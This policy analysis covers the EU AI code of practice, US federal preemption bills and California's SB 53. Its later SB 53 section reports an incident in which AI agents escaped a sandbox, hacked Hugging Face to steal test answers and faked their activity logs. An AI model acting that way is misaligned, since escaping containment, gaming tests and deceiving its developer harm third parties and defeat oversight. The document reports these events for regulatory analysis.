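The first draft proposed outside testing for models with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Developers objected that the field had too few qualified assessors and that a strict mandate could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Some commenters wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted mandatory testing before every release.

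The chairs looked for a compromise in the second draft. Signatories would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" before release, but only for some risks. An outside assessment was necessary if the company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond those of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. To calm the fear of pre-approval, the chairs let companies reject an assessor's conclusions as long as they recorded the disagreement in their report on the model, which wasn't due until release.

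The third draft still required outside assessment both before and after release. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that argues the developers' case, asked the chairs to make this assessment optional. Under its proposed amendment, the code would have encouraged outside assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. A developer with a strong testing team would not have met the second condition, however dangerous its model was.

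The chairs didn't accept this. Under the final text, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own. Even a company with excellent in-house testers has to bring in outsiders, as it would have under the second draft if it couldn't show that its model added no risk. The final requirement has two exceptions:

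- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code came out.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. It also treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. A company that ran the two periods back to back and wanted to release a model on Monday, June 7, 2027 would have to open its call by April 12, or earlier if there were public holidays in between.

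Rules on access after release met much less resistance. The second draft proposed giving outside assessors access within 30 days of a request and letting them publish after 60 days' notice. The final code has no deadline for granting access, but a company generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The company also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Companies must give some evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can study what the model can do when it isn't refusing requests.

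Legislators in California and New York had removed mandatory outside checks from their bills after companies objected. The proposal may have survived in Europe because independent experts controlled the text and companies could refuse to sign it.

### How the code assigns responsibility for risk

It may be unclear who inside a company is supposed to object to a dangerous release. The first draft dealt with this in several measures. Commenters pointed out that companies are organized differently and that some have no clear division between a board and executives. The chairs merged the measures into one commitment and adopted the broader term "management body" from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

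Other commenters wanted stronger oversight, so the second draft also suggested ways to measure whether a company had met the commitment. One was to make part of the supervisory body responsible for risk, "for example by establishing an audit or risk committee". An internal audit team would report directly to that part of the body, giving it evidence that hadn't passed through management.

The final code turns this into four roles and states that a company presumably meets the requirement if it fills all of them in a suitable way:

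| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar person, backed by internal audit |

The third role matters most in a dispute over a launch date. An executive who runs both product development and the risk assessment would miss their own target by delaying the product. The code therefore requires companies that use the presumption to separate the two jobs, although small companies get simpler rules. A company can choose another structure, but it must show that it has still defined the responsibilities clearly. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing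 power.

In their submission in the German register, the developers objected to many other parts of the third draft but not to this one. That fits the way the chairs had written it, with a firm aim and some freedom in how to reach it. A large company would also have found it awkward to argue against making anyone in particular responsible.

### What the code took from company frameworks

The code borrows its basic method from the companies. Like Anthropic's scaling policy, it ties safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Every signatory must assess four risks: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. The first three were already familiar from company policies. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found considerable agreement between the code and the companies' frameworks.

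Under the code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of the code with five companies' frameworks, calls this a "go/no-go" decision. The American state laws require companies to describe how they make such decisions, but none contains this rule. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the rule has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

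The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but it must use measurable levels, add a safety margin and justify its choice. It must also show the AI Office its unredacted framework, so officials can challenge a weak definition.

The rules on responsibility also go beyond what most companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks, and the median score was 18 percent overall and zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median for risk governance as a whole was 20 percent, but a company that adopted the best practices already used within the group would have scored 75 percent. The scores measure written commitments, and a company might have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention. Even so, they suggest that the arrangements in the code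 were feasible but uncommon.

### Did the code exceed the Act?

Developers based this complaint mainly on Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory introduction, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate. They argued that a code meant to explain the Act couldn't make outside testing compulsory. Industry groups also called the third draft's outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The official description of the code helped their argument because it promised guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

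Developers are right that the Act doesn't require an outside evaluator for every new risk. Their complaint is weaker as an objection to the code, since a developer can decline to sign and defend its internal testing directly. Bengio argued for going further because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". But if officials came to treat the code as the minimum they would accept from anyone, the voluntary commitment would in practice become a new duty, and the developers' complaint would be much stronger.

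### Did industry weaken it?

Civil society groups had the opposite worry. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organization CDT, objected that the list of risks every company had to assess left out discrimination and privacy. The final list also leaves them out. Companies must consider both when they look for further risks, but may conclude that neither is systemic for their model. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticized the third draft for reducing transparency, which smaller companies rely on when they build on other developers' models.

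Changes between the second draft and the final text support some of this criticism. The second draft had a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers, but the final code mentions such protection only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The EU's whistleblower directive still applies. Companies must now review their frameworks at least every 12 months rather than every six. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see less than the AI Office does.

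The developers' submission makes it possible to check a few requests against the outcome:

| Request on the third draft | Final code |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Stop requiring an early adequacy assessment for each model | Replaced by reviews of the company's whole framework |
| Remove required qualifications for in-house evaluators | Qualifications are "indicative" |
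| Remove reporting of near misses | Needed only as supporting data in reports on actual incidents |
| Remove manipulation from the compulsory risks | Kept |

Developers got all or part of what they wanted on three of the five requests. This doesn't prove that the submission caused the changes, because other participants may have made the same requests and the chairs may have had their own reasons. The chairs' concessions were mostly on procedure, and they refused the two requests that would have removed a substantive safeguard. The evidence supports the claim that industry weakened particular provisions, but not that it got the code it wanted.

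### How a new proposal could enter

The AI Office reviews the code and can encourage and help organize updates to reflect new technology and risks. None of the safety chapter's ten commitments sets a date for this, so reformers should contact the office without waiting for it to announce a revision. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, has already asked for regular updates and more detail on outside evaluation.

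A proposal is more likely to succeed if it comes as replacement text, with the article of the Act that supports it and evidence that companies could comply. The developers' submission used much the same format, with a suggested amendment after almost every complaint. Someone worried that companies will claim too easily that they can't find evaluators could propose this addition to the second exception:

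> A Signatory that relies on this exception will send the AI Office its public call, a list of the evaluators that responded and its reasons for rejecting each one. It will repeat the search within three months of placing the model on the market.

The code already requires such a company to justify itself in its model report, so the amendment would only specify what evidence it must give. Opponents would find it harder to attack the amendment as a new obligation than to attack a proposal to abolish the exception that way.

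Some changes don't require revising the code. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A researcher who publishes a clearly better test for dangerous biological knowledge can argue that signatories now have to use it or something as good. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the Act, and the code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in line with that guidance. It could specify, for example, how hard a company must search for an evaluator.

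The EU may eventually replace much of the code with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, a benefit the code doesn't offer. Developers would have good reason to follow the standard instead, so a reformer who wins an amendment to the code should also try to get the same change into the standard while the standards bodies are still drafting it.

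## Seeking a federal law, and what it could do to state laws

The EU's AI Act binds developers in every member country. The United States has no equivalent, and its only statutes written for frontier developers are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal law could extend the duties in those laws to the whole country, override the state laws, or do both. The result would depend largely on the federal law's preemption clause, which determines how much state law it displaces.

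### A ceiling or a floor

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also take a whole subject away from the states. The dispute over frontier AI is mainly between two designs. A federal ceiling sets the most that any government may require, so states lose their own rules on the subject, including stricter ones. A federal floor sets the least, so states may keep or add stricter rules. In a bill, the difference can come down to one sentence, as in these two illustrations:

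A federal law could set a ceiling with a clause such as "No State may adopt or enforce a requirement for outside audits of frontier developers." It could instead set a floor with a clause such as "This Act displaces a State requirement for outside audits of frontier developers only if that requirement is less strict than the federal one."

Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. If Congress also required a yearly audit, the ceiling would remove the Illinois duty, but developers would still need an audit under federal law. The floor would keep both duties, and a single audit could probably satisfy both, since Illinois can accept an equivalent federal rule. In the first year, the public would notice little difference between the two designs.

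If Illinois legislators voted in 2029 to require audits every six months, that requirement could take effect under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling. The quality of the federal rule also matters much more under a ceiling, because if Congress required an audit only every three years, Illinois could not require them more often.

A federal floor can also be hard to apply, because it may be unclear whether the state or federal law is stricter. One might require more frequent audits while the other gives auditors better access. Drafters should specify whether courts compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

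### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Blocks state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Threatens lawsuits and loss of grants | New York and Illinois passed laws anyway |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Displaces rules on model development for three years | Its sponsors split it up |
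| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Displaces rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Referred to two House committees |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Displaces only weaker state rules | Unfinished on December 1 |

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating any federal rules in their place. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the vote that removed it. The count somewhat overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority once his side had clearly lost. Reformers could also learn little from the vote about how senators would vote on preemption that came with federal safety duties.

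President Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. His December 2025 order directed the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some money from states with such laws. The money came from a $42.5 billion broadband program, Broadband Breakfast reported. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that the order displaced no state law by itself. A state that depended on the broadband money might still hesitate to pass such a law, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month.

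In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have imposed safety duties on large frontier developers, including the six-monthly audits. In exchange, it would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

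The sponsors' explanation of how the draft would affect state frontier laws was confusing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "preempt" two California laws, on training data and watermarks, but "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's language could preempt all three frontier laws. Once Congress had federalized a state's law, the state could no longer improve it.

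*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry associations, BSA and ITI, backed the draft. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized the draft's preemption clause. House Democrats who lead on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The 269-page draft was also so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors therefore split it by subject. The parts on research, cybersecurity and similar matters went to the House Science Committee, which approved them over the summer. The safety duties and the preemption clause became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Splitting the draft let the less disputed parts advance, but the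 sponsors must now find a majority for the most disputed part without them.

### What the July bill would put in place of state law

The FRONTIER Act has a much narrower preemption clause than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this bill, and Capitol Releases attributes the change to the narrower clause. The group told the sponsors exactly what it objected to and said it was willing to work with them, and reformers who dislike a draft could do the same.

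The meaning of "new" might be disputed in court. Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not new because it is older than the federal act. The sponsors evidently disagree, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names all three state frontier laws as targets of the clause.

On the assumption that the sponsors' reading is correct, this is what the bill would do to the Illinois audit:

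| Question | Illinois law | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often? | Every year | Every year |
| What can the auditor see? | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff and systems |
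| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Who can seek the fine? | Illinois attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Could Illinois make the duty stricter? | Yes | No |

The federal duty is at least as strong in most of these respects. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A developer that was 60 days late could owe up to $60 million under the bill, but perhaps only $1 million under Illinois law if a court treated the delay as a single violation.

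The bill also goes further than any state law on several points. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, whereas the Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Companies would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods.

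That emergency power would also restrict the president. Federal officials could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, which gives the developer a hearing and a route to court. A sudden order like the one that blocked foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 might be unlawful if the government based it on such a risk.

Illinois would lose most of its control over the future of its audit duty. A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the secretary, would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If an administration that disliked regulation wrote weak requirements, no state could make up for them in the three areas.

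State enforcement would also be weaker than it looks. An Illinois attorney general who had opted in could sue a developer, but if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient US attorney general might therefore be able to end a strong state case by filing a federal one and settling it for little money.

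The July bill has two more weaknesses for reformers. Its preemption clause has no expiry date, whereas preemption in the June draft would have lapsed after three years. The clause also has no delayed start, even though the under secretary would have 180 days to write the framework rules. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, therefore asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes AVERI's statement among the endorsements.

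Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July bill also lacks the June draft's section on retaliation against whistleblowers. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, though, because they fall outside the three areas.

### What the November elections changed

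After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December.

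Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Trahan began rewriting the bill to set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum, so that it would displace only less strict state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

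Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan will probably find more support for a floor in the new House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats. They will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

Those majorities are too small to pass a law without Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. If the president vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

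A veto is a real possibility. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. A floor would also deny the president the limit on state laws he has sought since 2025. Trahan's revision may therefore make him less likely to sign the bill, though it may also help the bill pass the House.

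Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would take bills away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee but lost the party's leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Until the party settles this, a reformer has to keep several committee staffs informed, starting with Energy and Commerce, which now has the FRONTIER Act.

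Democrats also gained six governorships in the elections, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. If states do, companies will have a stronger reason to want a federal ceiling on state rules, and Democrats could use that to bargain for stricter federal duties.

### Executive orders are quick to make and quick to undo

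A president can act on frontier AI without waiting for Congress, but advisers and companies can weaken an order before he signs it. For example, earlier drafts of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The signed order gives it "up to" 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

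For a model due out on September 1, the 90-day version would have required the developer to hand it over by June 3. Under the signed order, the developer could wait until August 2 or later, because "up to" 30 days of access can mean as little as one day. Industry figures and David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the president, had lobbied against the longer period. Sacks called the reduction "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

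The order has other limits. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or permits. It covers only models that pass a classified test of their cyberattack abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set this standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders can't check either decision. Sacks said the order was meant for models that were a major advance in cyberattack abilities, not for every new version.

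The Biden administration's order of October 2023 had been stronger in one respect, because it imposed duties on developers. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require them to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

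The duties had lasted less than 15 months. No legislature had to vote on their removal, and companies did not have to argue against them in public. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of the 2026 order that the administration had found it needed "to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". An executive order can still be worth having, since it can start work within weeks and give officials experience that later informs a statute. Parts of an order can also survive its revocation, as the 10²⁶ threshold did. But the next president can remove any protection that exists only in an order.

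### The case for one national rule

Developers offer the same model in every state, and its dangers cross state borders. The White House made this argument in a framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Thierer adds that the Constitution gives Congress the leading role in protecting trade between the states.

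The federal government also has resources that no state can match, including classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. The June draft would have raised the testing center's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year. An Illinois order to suspend a dangerous model would leave its developer free to keep training it in Texas.

These are strong arguments for a federal law, but most do not require a ceiling. A floor would also give the whole country a minimum standard, a well-funded regulator and emergency powers. Only uniformity requires a ceiling, and the three state laws are so similar that companies would gain little from it now. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on what other states might do later.

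### The case for leaving states free

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would make federal law a ceiling on state legislation rather than a floor. He argues that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. The record on frontier AI supports him so far. States can also build on each other's laws, as Illinois did with audits.

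A ceiling would end that kind of improvement while the technology is changing fastest. If a new danger appeared in 2028, reformers could no longer take a proposal to whichever of the 50 state legislatures was most willing to act. They would need a majority in both houses of Congress and a president's signature, or an official willing to use existing powers.

But states can make mistakes too, and a badly drafted law in one large state can affect the whole country. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved in that direction, and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced.

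The middle position is persuasive. If a federal audit duty is already in force and at least as strict as the Illinois one, displacing the Illinois duty harms the public little in the short run. The harm is much greater when Congress displaces state laws on subjects it has not regulated, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

### Why a company may support a duty it opposed in a state

Some companies oppose audits or incident reports in a state bill and then support the same requirements in a federal one. These positions can be consistent, because the federal bill also offers them protection from other states' laws.

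In a hypothetical case, a developer pays $4 million a year for an audit and expects five more states to add duties costing $2 million a year each. Without a federal law, it will eventually pay $14 million a year. If a federal law requires the same audit and sets a ceiling, which bars states from adding duties, it will pay $4 million. If the law instead sets a floor, which lets states add duties, it may still pay $14 million. The developer therefore has good reason to support the ceiling and little reason to support the floor, even though the federal audit is the same under both.

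Protection from future laws may be worth more to a company than the savings. A company that fears a ban on risky releases, such as the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, would value a clause that blocked such bans. The June draft would probably have blocked them, because it covered everything a developer does before deployment. The July clause is less useful to such a company because it covers rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a release ban is not clearly any of these.

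A federal law would also bind competitors that now do less, and it would let companies focus their lobbying on one regulator. Companies may sincerely want good national rules as well.

A reformer can test a company's motives by asking whether it would support the same federal duties with a floor. If it would not, preemption is what the company is paying for, and the reformer should ask a high price. Someone who has to accept a ceiling could at least ask for this addition, which is an illustration:

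> (a) This section displaces a State requirement only after the corresponding federal requirement has taken effect.
>
> (b) If a court blocks the federal requirement, or the Under Secretary repeals or suspends it, States may again enforce their own.
>
> (c) This section expires three years after enactment unless Congress renews it. The federal requirements in this Act do not expire.

The first paragraph prevents the gap that worries AVERI. The second discourages a later administration from quietly dropping a rule, because the state laws would then return. Under the third, companies that wanted to keep the ceiling would have to go back to Congress in three years, and reformers could then ask for whatever the first law had left out. The June draft also had a three-year limit, but its audit and transparency duties would have expired with the preemption, leaving reformers much less to bargain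 with.

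## What binding requirements have changed so far

California's SB 53 is the only American frontier AI law with a track record, because it took effect in January 2026 and the New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 2027. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which the law forbids. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that the law did not require the company to report the attack.

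### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the model didn't need those safeguards, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the group answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

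Under SB 53, this was an alleged violation that could carry a fine, but a court would still have to decide what OpenAI's own document meant. If a framework requires extra monitoring for "highly autonomous" models but never defines the phrase, the company can say its new model doesn't qualify, and the state would have to prove that reading wrong. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

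### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, in four groups, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The last column of the table combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | What a good framework would contain | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers, and how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
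| Risk analysis and evaluation | A maximum acceptable risk, with measurable warning signs | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance, with evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who may object and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median but still miss almost half of the available marks, partly because no company scored 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

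Enforcement depends most on the wording. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company that briefly considers a pause and then continues development has kept that promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals.

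The grading involves judgment and covers only written commitments, but the scores are a useful baseline. Grading the 2027 frameworks on the same criteria would show whether legal force made companies' promises more precise or vaguer.

### Did SB 53 require a report on the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI says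 it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI had to report the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services only if it counted as deception of the developer, the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the definition of such deception into three elements, all of which must be present.

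| Element | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed their restrictions to steal test answers, and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | The test measured hacking inside a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI | The agents were taking a hacking test at the time |
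| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The agents attacked a real company without human direction | Financial damage was limited and nobody was injured |

KQED reads the second element more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, which excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behavior, fits the statute better. The evidence on the first element is stronger now than when they wrote in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they did, but METR's August report revealed the faked logs. The third element is still the hardest to establish.

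Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. This was about two weeks before METR published its evidence about the logs. His office later said that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The state would have learned very little from a report. It needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The public would have learned even less, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the office publishes only an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names, so outsiders can't check how many reports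 California has received from a particular company.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily on July 21 and later let METR and Redwood Research investigate. But the investigation had limits, so the public learned much more about the agents' conduct than about the company's. OpenAI restricted the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

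Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

Two other duties in SB 53 may have applied. One is a developer's duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at its "critical" level of cyberattack ability, and several experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. If the experts were right and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI could have violated SB 53 without owing the state an incident report. The attorney general would need the company's internal test results to prove a violation.

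The other is the duty to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, has set up a confidential channel for them, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the danger. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

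State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, since that bill required yearly audits and had a broader definition of a safety incident. It's much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because an auditor might have visited months before the test and missed the flaw in the sandbox.

### California sues under older laws

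Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business conduct, and public nuisance law covers conditions that endanger the community.

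Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it didn't comply with its own internal policies. That resembles the conduct SB 53 penalizes. The Unfair Competition Law generally lets the state rely on a breach of another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could matter in the case even though the caption does not cite it.

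The older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides a fine, while under the older laws Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and the civil penalties would be $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but 100,000 misled customers would come to $250 million.

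During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, information that SB 53's reporting system did not make public. Bonta complains that the company otherwise sent mostly blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

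Officials elsewhere have also pressured OpenAI without a frontier AI law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who demanded answers about the same attack. So a reformer in a state without such a law can still take evidence of a dangerous or misleading practice to the attorney general.

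### What the European Commission can now demand

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using access through the model's interface or source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

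A developer that ignores a request for information, or gives a misleading answer, can face the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for either without first proving that its testing was unsafe. California's emergency office receives only a short incident report, and Bonta had to use a general investigative power to get more information.

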